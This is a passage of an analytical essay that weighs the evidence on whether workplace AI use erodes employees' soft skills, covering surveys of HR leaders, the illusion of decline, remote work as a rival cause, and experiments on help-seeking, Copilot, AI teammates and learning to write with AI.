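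Emanuel and colleagues counted comments and checked code quality, so they did not measure soft skills. But asking for help, taking criticism and explaining a mistake kindly are soft skills, and the engineers had fewer chances to practise them. The comment data end in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. An HR leader who notices in 2026 that junior staff ask fewer questions than they did in 2019 may be seeing the effect of remote work.

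The study also supports the other side. Engineers who had sat with their teams before the closures wrote better code when everyone worked from home, which suggests that contact with colleagues builds lasting ability. They also wrote less to each other online, rather than writing more to make up for lost conversations, which fits the claim that nothing at work automatically replaces lost contact. If remote work can deprive beginners of practice, AI that answers their questions could do so too, and a beginner who works from home with a chatbot might lose practice for both reasons.

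Hiring is the remaining candidate, and remote work may have affected it too. Mentoring takes time, and while the retailer's offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams. When the offices closed and mentoring became harder, the company hired people who needed less of it. More than half of its new engineers were under 29 before the closures, less than a third during them, and more than half again after the return to the office.

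Emanuel and colleagues found a similar pattern in national data. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment among young American graduates rose by 0.63 percentage points. They estimate that remote work added 0.65 points for those in occupations that people can do from home. Since 61% of young graduates work in these occupations, remote work would account for about 0.4 points, or 64%, of the overall rise. The gap between young and older graduates in these occupations opened before generative AI spread, and it remained after the economists accounted for each occupation's exposure to AI. They caution that other factors may have contributed.

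A company with fewer beginners has less mentoring to do, even if everyone in it mentors as well as before. That could explain part of what BCG's executives see. It explains General Assembly's 52% less well, because a workforce with fewer beginners should on average communicate better, at least for the first few years. Hiring also isn't entirely separate from AI, since Emanuel and colleagues cite recent research which found that generative AI also reduces demand for junior workers. When a company cuts junior roles because AI can do the work, AI deprives young people of practice even if they have never used it.

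All of these causes may contribute. To find out how much AI adds, researchers would have to compare heavy and light AI users with similar jobs, similar experience and the same number of days in the office. The views differ on four questions, and the table shows how someone who holds each view would probably answer them.

| Question | AI erodes soft skills | Thinking skills are at greater risk | AI can teach soft skills | No decline has been shown |
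|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the opinions of HR leaders show a decline? | Yes, they see the staff at work | Yes, but mainly in judgment | Perhaps, but it need not continue | No, someone has to test skills |
| Do people who work with AI turn to colleagues less? | Yes, and they lose practice | Some do, but empathy lasts | Perhaps, but AI can provide practice | Perhaps, but remote work came first |
| Does AI help weaken people's own communication skills? | Yes, especially in beginners | Much less than it weakens thinking | It depends on how they use it | Nobody knows how much, if at all |
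| Can training protect soft skills? | Only with enough practice on people | Yes, but judgment needs it more | Yes, and AI can provide it | Perhaps, but first find the cause |

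## Whether the opinions of HR leaders can show a decline

Anyone who cites the 52% as evidence that soft skills have declined is inferring that the 510 respondents' views are typical of HR and learning leaders, and that those leaders are right about their employees' skills. Statisticians have a formula for part of the uncertainty in the first inference. The second depends on how well people notice changes in others, and psychologists have found that they are often bad at this.

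### The margin of error

The 52% is about 265 people, ten more than half of the sample. Even if General Assembly had picked its respondents at random from all leaders at large companies, a different draw could easily have moved that number by ten or twenty. The standard error measures how much a percentage typically varies from one random sample to the next:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 510) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

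About 95% of random samples of this size give a result within 4.3 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true share. The 95% interval therefore runs from 47.7% to 56.3%, which includes an even split. If leaders were exactly divided, about one random sample in five would still contain 265 or more who blame AI. General Assembly would have needed a sample of roughly 2,400 for a result of 52% to establish that most leaders hold this view.

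Whether the true figure is 48% or 56% hardly matters to the argument about erosion, since about half of these leaders would see damage either way. A bigger problem is that the formula accounts only for chance variation in who gets sampled. It assumes that every leader was equally likely to be chosen, which is not true of most business surveys. Polling firms often recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small payment. Many leaders never join a panel, and those who do can choose which invitations to accept.

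Suppose that 45% of all leaders thought AI was degrading soft skills, and that 4% of them accepted the invitation because the subject interested them, against 3% of the others (the numbers are invented). The worried leaders would then make up

(0.45 × 4) / (0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 3) = 52%

of the sample. A larger sample would not help. With 51,000 respondents recruited in the same way, General Assembly would get 52% again, with a margin of error of only 0.4 points around the wrong number.

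Panels also include people who click through without reading. For one study in *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), two psychologists paid 999 Americans from an online panel to rate other people's kindness and honesty. They hid an instruction to type the word "sky" among the questions. Of the 999 people, 181 didn't type it, and another 120 contradicted answers they had just given. The psychologists dropped all 301, which made no meaningful difference to their results. Neither Lagonsin nor Tilo reports whether General Assembly made such checks.

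### What the wording can do

People tend to agree with the statements they are shown in surveys, a habit known as acquiescence. In an experiment described in Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. In a second group, drawn at random from the same population, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. The two shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they got.

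If General Assembly asked leaders whether they agreed that AI use is degrading soft skills, some of the 265 might also have agreed that it is improving them. This tendency to agree with statements, called acquiescence, tends to be weaker among educated people, so it is probably less common among heads of HR than in the general public. But a shift of three points would turn this majority into a minority. Asking leaders to choose between "degrading", "no effect" and "improving" would largely avoid the problem.

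### Seeing a decline that may not be there

Even with a perfect sample and a fair question, the leaders had to compare their employees now with their employees before AI, and most had only their memories of the earlier period. General Assembly did not ask the same people in 2021 how well their staff handled conflict, so nobody can check what they remember against what they thought at the time.

People can badly misremember what earlier generations were like. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) asked 3,458 American adults across five studies how young people today compare with earlier generations. Participants believed that the young had become less respectful of their elders, less intelligent and less fond of reading. How much decline they saw depended on their own traits. Authoritarian people were especially likely to think the young had become less respectful, intelligent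 people to think the young had become less intelligent, and well-read people to think the young enjoyed reading less.

*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, a later study of the same effect, explains how memory contributes. A well-read woman assumes that her childhood classmates were well-read too. She remembers them as keener readers than they were, so today's children seem worse by comparison. Protzko and Schooler tested this by falsely telling some participants that they were poorly read. These participants remembered the children of the past as less keen on reading, and saw less of a decline.

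HR leaders usually rose to their jobs partly by being good with people. If the effect extends to communication, which Protzko and Schooler did not test, these leaders are especially likely to remember the recruits of ten years ago as better communicators than those recruits really were.

Mastroianni and Gilbert studied beliefs about kindness, honesty and respect, which are closer to soft skills. They collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents saw a decline, and the year of the survey made no significant difference. The psychologists also examined 107 questions about the present, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?", which about 4.5 million people had answered between 1965 and 2020. If people had been getting worse for decades, these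 answers should have got worse too, but they hardly changed.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together cause the illusion. People pay more attention to bad news about others than to good, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. Heads of HR are more exposed to bad news than most people, because employees who settle a quarrel themselves don't file a grievance.

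If this explanation is right, people should judge those they know more fairly, and in one study they did. Participants said that the friends, relatives and coworkers they had known in both 2005 and 2020 had become kinder and more honest over those years. But they rated the younger people who had entered their lives since 2005 below the older people who had left. The head of HR at a firm of 150 may therefore judge long-standing colleagues fairly, while one responsible for 20,000 people they don't know is in the position that produces the illusion. Both may be too hard on recent recruits, the group that most worries those who think AI erodes soft skills.

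Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a blog post, questions whether the psychologists have shown that morals held steady. Most of their data on the present come from 2000 to 2015, which may be too short for a slow change to appear. They also called the answers stable because the year explained less than 1% of the variation in almost every case. Yet on one question, the share of respondents who thought most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% in fifty years, even though the year explained only 0.8% of the variation.

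The arithmetic supports the blog's claim. If a share falls evenly from 45% to 30%, the variance due to the year is 0.15² / 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers around the 37.5% average is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234, because people differ so much in any given year. The year therefore accounts for only about 0.8% as much variance as the individual answers contain. That statistic can look like no change even though the share of trusting people has fallen by a third, and an employer would want to know about a fall in soft skills on that scale.

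Another reason every generation sees decline, according to the post, is that people judge by the standards they grew up with, and by those standards they may be right. A head of HR who learned that a serious disagreement calls for a conversation may think two employees communicate poorly if they resolve one by exchanging messages. She has noticed a real change, but whether it is a loss of skill depends on whether the messages work.

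These objections don't undermine the finding that people reported decline at much the same rate for seventy years, which is the finding that matters most for interpreting the 52%. To judge that figure, we would need to know how many leaders would have reported damage even if AI had done none. The 52% is strong evidence of a decline if only 10% would have done so, but almost no evidence if about half would have.

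One way to avoid relying on memory is to have observers rate the people in front of them at two different times. Downey and Gibbs (2020), in an article also called *Kids These Days*, did this to test the belief that screens had damaged American children's social skills. They used government studies in which teachers rated how well pupils got on with others, comparing children who started kindergarten in 1998 with those who started in 2010, when screens were a much bigger part of childhood. Teachers rated the later cohort's social skills no lower than the earlier one's. Children who spent a lot of time on screens also developed much like those who spent little, although ratings were slightly lower for those who visited gaming or social networking sites many times a day.

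Teachers may have come to expect less as children changed, so their ratings could hide a decline. The study also concerns children and screens, so it isn't evidence of how chatbots affect office workers. But it shows that a plausible and widely held belief about technology and social skills can turn out to have little support when researchers compare ratings made at the time.

### What employers blamed before

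General Assembly had asked about soft skills before, though with different questions. In October 2024 it surveyed 393 vice-presidents and directors in the United States and Britain about entry-level workers. *Entry-level Workers Less Prepared for Work Than Five Years Ago* reports that 49% chose a lack of soft skills as the main reason these workers seem unprepared, while 28% chose the wrong attitude and 13% a lack of technical skills. A year later, 56% blamed a lack of soft skills. General Assembly's *Entry-level workers still seen as unprepared* (2025) presents this result under the heading "The soft skills crisis deepens".

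The increase among leaders is less certain than that heading suggests. The 651 leaders cited in the 2025 results are the total for both years, so only about 258 answered in the second year. With samples of 393 and 258, the margin of error on the difference is nearly eight points, which is larger than the rise. A change in the mix of countries may also have contributed. In 2025, 58% of American leaders blamed soft skills but only 41% of British ones, so a larger share of Americans would have raised the overall figure even if nobody had changed their mind. Among employed adults, the share rose from 37% to 42%, and chance is a less likely explanation for that rise because the company surveyed more of them.

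Two other results from these surveys fit the pattern that Mastroianni and Gilbert describe. The share of leaders who considered entry-level employees very or completely prepared rose from 12% to 22% in a year. But the share who considered them less prepared than entry-level employees of five years earlier barely changed, going from 54% to 53%.

General Assembly reports that over the same year, the share of leaders who said their teams use AI regularly rose from 48% to 75%. If AI were causing the sense of decline, more leaders would probably have seen a decline as AI spread. But one year is a short time to test this, and being prepared for a job involves more than soft skills.

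Neither survey's published results list AI as a cause of the missing skills. In 2024, a third of the executives said that their companies gave new employees inadequate training. The 2025 results mention AI mainly as competition for entry-level jobs, with 83% of workers thinking it at least somewhat likely that AI could do most of those jobs as well as people. General Assembly may not have offered AI as a possible explanation, so its absence from the results doesn't rule it out. But the complaint was about new employees, and AI at work had had little time to affect them, although some may have relied on chatbots at university.

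This older complaint was most common at big employers, the only kind in the November survey. In 2025, 64% of leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees blamed soft skills, compared with 41% at small companies.

A leader who says that AI use is degrading soft skills is judging both that the skills have declined and that AI is the cause, and people often blame new technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that Americans who had not grown up with a given technology or social change were 56% more likely to believe that it corrupts the young than those who had. Hardly anyone still worries about jazz, but participants did worry about smartphones and the internet.

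No HR leader today grew up with generative AI, but that does not make their fears groundless. Two-thirds of the people who had grown up with social media still thought it was a bad influence. However, a head of HR sees only what happened at her own company after it adopted AI, so she cannot tell how the same employees would have turned out without it.

### The sponsor's interest

General Assembly, the survey's sponsor, stands to gain if employers believe that using AI creates a need for soft skills training, because it says its live courses provide that training. Its *Are today's entry-level employees ready for the job?* (2024) follows a finding about missing soft skills with advice to choose live, instructor-led training, and ends by promoting the company's own courses.

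The company's commercial interest is a reason to check where it could have affected the result, such as in which questions the company asked, how it worded them, whom it invited and which answers it publicised. That interest does not make the 52% wrong, but the gaps in the published method matter more than they would if a university had run the survey.

General Assembly has also published results that do little for its sales. In 2025 it reported that leaders' opinion of beginners had improved and that 80% of leaders thought their companies trained new employees adequately. A seller of AI courses also takes a small risk by announcing that AI use damages people's skills. Anyone who dismissed the survey because of its sponsor would also have to dismiss much of the rival evidence, since consulting firms and software companies paid for it.

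Taylor (2025), who runs a survey of learning professionals with six company sponsors, asks readers to treat the results with caution because they measure sentiment: "Fervent feelings about AI do not predict its future." The same caution applies to feelings about what AI has already done to employees.

### What HR leaders see and tests miss

HR leaders can answer some of these objections well, because they deal with far more employees than any single manager does and hear about things a test would not detect. Suppose two designers at the advertising agency have stopped speaking and send each other AI-written messages instead. Both might handle a disagreement well in an exercise with an actor. The head of HR knows that they no longer do so in practice, because their team leader has come to her twice about it. When people still have a skill but use it less, her account is better evidence than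 any test of unaided skill. She may also have grievance files, exit interviews and client complaints from before the agency bought its AI assistant, so she need not rely on memory.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's data partly support her. Americans who saw moral decline in general could still recognise progress on particular matters, and 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. This suggests that people judge specific changes better than broad ones. A head of HR who reports that disputes that used to end with a conversation between colleagues now reach her in writing deserves more trust than one who only ticks a box to say that skills are degrading.

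Others share the leaders' opinion. A third of BCG's executives had noticed less collaboration, and THE Journal's *Study* (2026) describes IBM research in which employees reported that some of the human capabilities that matter most at work are being eroded. Agreement is strong evidence when observers form their views independently, but these groups may have influenced each other, because managers talk to their staff and both read articles about AI and skills. Some leaders are also acting on their belief. Tilo reports a RedThread Research study which found that learning leaders are "deliberately building" the expertise that AI may erode. This suggests that they sincerely believe there is a problem, though they could still be mistaken.

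The survey gives a reason to doubt how closely HR leaders can track skills. Lagonsin reports that 26% of them said it is a major challenge to tell real competence from mere completion of an AI course. It must be harder still to tell whether someone who has taken no course is slowly getting worse at calming people down. Grassi urges companies to measure changes in behaviour and skill instead of counting how many people took a course. The claim that AI is degrading soft skills should also be tested by measuring those changes.

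### How to measure a decline

To find out whether AI use erodes soft skills, researchers would have to test the same workers several times without AI, while some used AI more than others between tests. Suppose an agency plans to give 300 account managers an AI assistant. Each manager first answers an angry client's email without AI and spends ten minutes with an actor playing an aggrieved colleague. The agency then randomly picks half of them to get the assistant at once, and the others get it a year later. Everyone takes the test again, with new cases, after six and twelve months.

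Lots decide who gets the assistant because people who already struggle with difficult emails might otherwise choose to use AI most, and AI would then appear to have caused their difficulty. Experienced judges mark all the emails and recordings together at the end, so that their standards cannot change from one year to the next. They don't know who had the assistant or when each test took place.

Suppose the average mark falls from 70 to 66 among those with the assistant, and rises from 70 to 71 among the others, who have had another year of practice (the marks are invented). The estimated effect of the assistant is

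(66 − 70) − (71 − 70) = −5 points.

Even with a perfect memory, a head of HR who compared the whole staff with the year before would see a fall of only 1.5 points and could not tell what caused it.

If marks vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, such a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. That is about 280 employees in total, just over half the number of leaders General Assembly surveyed.

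The researchers would also have to analyse beginners separately and record how often people still handle difficult conversations themselves. A year may be too short to show a decline in experienced staff, since someone who has spent twenty years calming clients down is unlikely to forget how in twelve months.

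## Whether people who work with AI turn to colleagues less

A trial like that would test the whole erosion argument, but it would take a year and a willing employer. Researchers have already studied one premise of the argument, that AI replaces interactions in which office workers practise soft skills. If people with an AI assistant still go to their colleagues as often as before, they keep much of that practice, even if the assistant writes their emails.

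### Why people ask, and why they don't

When the account manager considers asking a colleague for help, she has to decide whether the advice is worth the embarrassment of admitting she is stuck. Chow and colleagues review earlier help-seeking research, where this is known as the help-seeker's dilemma.

AI may make a worker less likely to ask a colleague for help. Once the assistant has drafted a decent reply, she has less to gain from a second opinion. Asking may also become more embarrassing, because a colleague could wonder why she didn't just ask the AI, or she might have to admit that the AI wrote the draft.

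### What workers say they would do

To test whether AI has this effect, Chow and colleagues asked 248 American knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) to imagine an office where a presentation was due that day. Each participant read ten short scenarios, two in which they did a task without AI and eight in which they used an AI tool. The task was to brainstorm ideas, get feedback on a draft, look up information, or seek reassurance about their view of the work.

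The AI scenarios also differed in whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it, whether it was a general chatbot or one with access to the company's documents, and whether colleagues could see the conversation with it. With four tasks, that makes 32 AI scenarios (4 × 2 × 2 × 2). There were four more scenarios without AI, one for each task.

After each scenario, participants rated statements about a named colleague on a scale from 1 to 5. The help-seeking score averages their ratings of whether they would value, seek, and act on the colleague's feedback on the task. The connection score averages their ratings of whether they would feel comfortable involving the colleague and whether they would rather work without them (scored in reverse). The researchers dropped 16 ratings completed in under ten seconds, leaving 2,444.

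With AI, help-seeking was 0.24 points lower and connection 0.25 points lower. The standard errors are about 0.04, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A fall of 0.24 is equivalent to about one person in four answering one step lower on the scale and everyone else answering the same. People still leaned towards asking for help, with average scores between 3.6 and 4 for every task. The effect on help-seeking varied with the task.

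| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 | Yes |
| Getting feedback on a draft | −0.26 | Yes |
| Seeking reassurance | −0.17 | No |
| Looking up information | −0.12 | No |

AI made little difference to whether people wanted to ask a colleague for information, partly because they were reluctant to bother a colleague for facts even without it. The change in brainstorming is more worrying. The published estimates imply that people without AI wanted a colleague for brainstorming almost as much as for reassurance, while people with AI wanted one only slightly more than for looking things up. One participant trusted AI to produce better ideas than coworkers would.

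It made no significant difference whether the AI assisted or did the whole task. Staff who are told to use AI only as an assistant may therefore still ask each other less.

Visibility mattered much more. When colleagues could not see the AI conversation, help-seeking was 0.31 points lower than when they could. About half of the AI scenarios were of each kind, so we can roughly estimate how far each fell below work without AI:

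visible AI use: 0.24 − 0.31/2 ≈ 0.09 points lower
private AI use: 0.24 + 0.31/2 ≈ 0.39 points lower

Most of the loss therefore came from private use. Participants said that if a colleague could already see the problem, they would not have to describe it from scratch, and the colleague would know they had tried to solve it themselves. Chow and colleagues also warn that a coworker pulled into a long AI conversation has to read it all before helping.

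In real offices, many people prefer to keep their AI use to themselves. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 19 knowledge workers in the winter of 2024–25. Tips from colleagues had helped them learn to use AI, but they saw removing every trace of AI from their work as a mark of expertise. That left them with fewer chances to share what they knew.

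Chow and colleagues also conclude that ordinary staff's relationships with coworkers are more vulnerable than managers' are. This would matter for the argument about beginners, but the evidence is weak. Only 21 participants were managers, and the comparison uses only the AI scenarios, so it can't rule out that managers are more willing to ask for help with or without AI.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it measured intentions in imagined situations. People who intend to consult a colleague may not do so, and in a real office the colleague may start the conversation. Every participant read scenarios with and without AI, so some probably guessed what the researchers were looking for. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Sceptics might keep asking colleagues as before.

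Earlier studies have had mixed results. A survey of service employees in China found that those who worked more with AI sought less help. Other research found that frequent AI users were lonelier at work, but that AI use also increased their need for company, which led them to help colleagues more.

### What happened to email and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did rather than what they intended to do. It studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft. The 66 large firms that took part recruited 7,137 workers, and a randomly chosen half got the tool. For six months, software logs recorded how long everyone spent on email and in meetings, but not what they wrote or said.

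Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 hours less than those who were not, and that average includes the one in ten who never opened it. For those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving is 3.6 hours, or 31%.

The researchers could not get the second figure by comparing regular users with everyone else, because people who take to AI may have had different habits to begin with. They relied on the random offer instead. In essence, they divided the effect of the offer by the amount it raised the share of regular users, which the two published estimates imply was about 36 percentage points:

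1.29 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours a week.

The 3.6-hour figure assumes that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on that assumption, so it is the better guide to what happened when a firm gave people the tool and let them use it as they liked.

Contact with other people hardly changed. Regular users replied to about 14 email conversations a week, the same as they would have without Copilot. They had spent a little over five hours a week in meetings, and this rose by an estimated 11 minutes, which could be chance. A fall of more than two minutes a week is unlikely.

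This is good evidence against the idea that an AI assistant quickly reduces the number of meetings people have. It is less reassuring about writing, because people dealt with the same number of email conversations in much less time, and the logs don't show whether they did so by reading summaries or by sending the assistant's drafts. The account manager loses little practice if she reads summaries of long email chains, but if she sends the assistant's drafts, she loses practice in working out what to say.

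The time saved did not go into meetings either. Regular users gained about four hours a week in email-free stretches of at least half an hour. They may have spent some of that time chatting at a colleague's desk, which the logs would have missed, but nothing in the result suggests they talked more.

The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when each firm could buy only 300 licences. The typical participant had one close coworker with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues point out that people can change how they handle their own email, but they need others to agree to shorter or fewer meetings. They found no significant difference in teams where more coworkers had Copilot, but even in those teams only 37% had it on average. AI assistants have also become far more capable since then, so a company where everyone uses one might now see a different result.

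In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey about generative AI and productivity, more than 90% of developers similarly reported no change in how often they met, how long they spent in meetings, or how many work emails they wrote. This was true of both frequent and infrequent AI users.

These results do not contradict the scenario experiment, because the two concern different kinds of contact. Weekly meetings are scheduled whether or not anyone needs help. People usually ask a colleague "Can you look at this before I send it?" by chat or at their desk, and the main results of the Copilot trial cover neither. AI could halve the number of such requests without affecting meetings.

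### When AI takes a colleague's place

Two experiments went further and replaced the colleague with AI for some participants. Both assigned partners at random, so they can't show whether people would have chosen a person or AI. But they do show what changes when the partner is AI, and why an employer might like the result.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, revised October 2026), Ju and Aral gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. Each worked online with either a stranger or an AI agent that could chat, edit the text and choose pictures. Nobody told them which they had, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI.

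People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, or about 35 each instead of 22. All of these messages went to software, so the higher count doesn't show that AI made people more communicative. The share of messages that were social or emotional was 11 percentage points lower, and the share about the task was 9 points higher. People mostly gave the AI instructions, such as asking for a picture of a professional at a desk. In one pair of humans, one partner suggested blue, the other explained why green might be better, and they agreed to try both. According to the erosion argument, people who work with AI lose practice at small negotiations like this.

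Participants with an AI partner also made 50% more advertisements per person. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the AI's help and how much from not having to agree with another human. In the human pairs, people who sent a larger share of friendly messages produced more, but among those working with AI, the friendlier ones made advertisements that raters liked less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a brisk style helps when working with AI and hurts when working with people. The participants were strangers who worked for only 40 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether someone who gives orders to software all day becomes brusque with colleagues.

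In the second experiment, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran one-day online workshops for staff of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in mid-2024. Participants developed product ideas for their own business units, working either alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, and either with or without a tool based on GPT-4. The version published in 2026 covers 791 of the participants. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much that comparison group varied.

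| How they worked | Quality of the proposal | Rise in positive feelings over the task |
|---|---|---|
| In a pair, without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 |
| In a pair, with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 |

For people who already had AI, adding a colleague raised average quality by only 0.02. AI also reduced the need to consult the other department. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff marketable ones, but with AI both groups proposed a similar mix. A manager who saw only these results might stop pairing people up.

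Other results favour pairs. Participants each came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people using AI, whether alone or in pairs. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal ranked in the top tenth. About 15% of their proposals ranked that high, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI, though that gap could be chance.

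Over a single day, people who worked alone with AI became at least as enthusiastic as those who worked with another person. If that enthusiasm lasted, they would have little reason to seek company. It apparently did not last at Anthropic. In a podcast interview quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, Fung said the Claude Code team's loneliness set in "after a while". Such loneliness might send people back to their colleagues.

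### A company where AI answers first

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic's staff had AI available every day, as did most of their colleagues. Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier.

About half said their teams collaborated the same way as before. Others had much less contact with colleagues, including one person who worked far more with Claude than with any colleague. Another reported relying on the team 80% less but still talking to them about the remaining 20%, which was "crucial". Claude answered that person's routine questions, leaving the difficult ones for colleagues.

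The share of questions that go to AI doesn't show whether people talk to each other less, because the total number of questions can also change. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude, but the same person also asked far more questions than before. Suppose they used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now ask 40 in total (the numbers are invented). Colleagues would then get between four and eight, fewer than before. If the total were 100, colleagues would get between ten and twenty, at least as many as before.

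The senior engineer who was sad to get fewer questions from junior staff also thought that they now got better answers and learned faster. The engineer presumably meant learning to program, not learning to deal with senior colleagues.

The study relies on people's memories of their own habits, and they were describing their employer's product. Its evidence of where heavy use may lead still fits the scenario experiment, because the contact people described losing was mostly questions and mentoring.

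AI also gives colleagues new things to talk about. An Anthropic spokesperson told Rogelberg that engineers used to program in pairs to get through a tough problem, and increasingly do it to see how a colleague uses the AI tools. They are still spending time together, but watching a colleague use a tool probably gives them less practice at disagreeing than working through a hard problem together.

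### Whether fewer conversations mean weaker skills

The evidence suggests that people who use AI heavily ask their colleagues fewer questions, but that their meetings and email conversations did not decline, at least in 2024. None of these studies tested whether anyone became worse at dealing with people, and there are good reasons why asking fewer questions might do little harm.

Many of those questions are interruptions. When a colleague asks the account manager for the third time where the invoice template is, neither learns much about handling people. Chow and colleagues cite research on "collaborative overload", in which constant requests for help exhaust employees. Someone who gets five questions a day instead of fifteen may answer them more patiently.

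How much workers lose by asking AI instead of a colleague also depends on the kind of help they used to get. Researchers distinguish between asking how to solve a problem and asking someone to solve it for you. If the account manager used to have a senior colleague write her difficult emails, she loses little by having AI write them instead. She loses more if the two of them used to talk through why the client was angry and what he might accept.

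The scenario experiment found the largest drops in the more valuable conversations, brainstorming and getting feedback on a draft. In brainstorming, people have to defend an idea, give one up, or tactfully tell a colleague that theirs won't work. Getting feedback means taking criticism. Dull questions are useful too. A request for the invoice template can turn into a conversation about the client, and questions like this are the easiest way for a nervous beginner to start talking to senior staff.

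Better records of messages and meetings would not be enough to show whether people who work with AI turn to colleagues less, because AI may write part of the messages. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in the customer service department of the Chinese company Alibaba. When AI suggested replies, agents' messages became longer and used a richer vocabulary, while customers wrote less. The agents spent no more time typing, so much of the extra wording probably came from the AI. Someone who saw only the chat records could conclude that the agents were communicating more.

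A trial that tests people's skills without AI could answer the question if the researchers also tracked conversations between colleagues. They would need to assign whole teams instead of individuals, because a person's contact with colleagues also depends on whether those colleagues have AI. Some teams would get no assistant, some would get a private one, and some would get one whose conversations the whole team can see. If visibility has the effect the scenarios suggest, teams with the visible assistant would keep asking each other for help and teams with the private one would do so less. Company systems could count meetings and messages without anyone reading the messages, and participants could record questions asked in person in a short weekly diary.

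Such a trial needs more than the 140 people per group that would be enough if the researchers assigned individuals, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. Suppose the teams have eight members, and a tenth of the variation in marks lies between teams (an invented but plausible figure). The number required then grows by a factor of

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7,

to about 240 people, or 30 teams, in each group. Three groups would take 720 people, a tenth of the number in the Copilot trial.

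If the teams with the private assistant asked each other less and scored worse than those with the visible one, reduced contact would be the likely cause of the lower scores. If they asked each other less but scored just as well, the conversations they missed were poor practice for soft skills. If both groups with AI scored worse than the teams without it, even though those with the visible assistant talked as much as ever, the harm would have to come from something other than reduced contact, such as letting AI write their messages.

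## Whether AI help weakens people's own communication skills

An account manager may talk to her colleagues as much as ever and still get worse at writing to clients, because an AI assistant does that writing for her. Only a test without the assistant would show the decline, and many studies of AI at work don't include one.

Studies that test people only while they are using AI can miss its effect on how well they do without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor however they liked got practice grades 48% higher than students without it, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without the tutor. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles.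 Predictions of how well people would do alone were too high when they were based on scores from puzzles solved with AI available.

Both experiments concern reasoning. The evidence closest to soft skills comes from studies of cover letters, customer service chats and quarrels. Only some of it shows what people can do without AI.

### Learning to write from AI

The most thorough tests of writing are the cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025 under the title *Learning not cheating*. In the first experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. One group practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly revised their text, a second group practised alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, on a page that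 blocked copying and pasting. Most took a similar test the next day.

Another of the experiments, with 2,003 people, had a group that only read a letter revised by AI in place of the group that did not practise. The table shows how each group's unaided letters differed from those of people who had practised alone, in standard deviations.

| How they had practised | Experiment | Test the same day | Test a day later |
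|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI tool | 2,238 people | +0.38 | +0.41 |
| Not at all | 2,238 people | about −0.09 | −0.05 |
| With the AI tool | 2,003 people | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| By reading an AI letter only | 2,003 people | +0.37 | +0.32 |

A difference of 0.38 means that the average person who had practised with AI wrote a better letter than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The AI group had typed less and spent slightly less time practising. Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, and nearly two-thirds of them expected practising alone to work better than practising with AI.

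The second row of the table shows that people who practised alone wrote hardly any better than people who had not practised, so the AI tool was compared with practice that taught almost nothing. That practice lasted about four minutes, with no employer who might reply. The account manager who writes her own emails for a year gets hundreds of replies from clients, some of whom tell her plainly what she did wrong. The experiment doesn't show that AI teaches more than that kind of practice.

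The marking may also have favoured the AI group, because an AI model, GPT-4o, marked each letter on how well it followed the same five principles that the practice tool used to revise letters. Human readers noticed less of a difference. When they compared letters from two groups and picked the applicant they would rather interview, they chose people who had practised with AI 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

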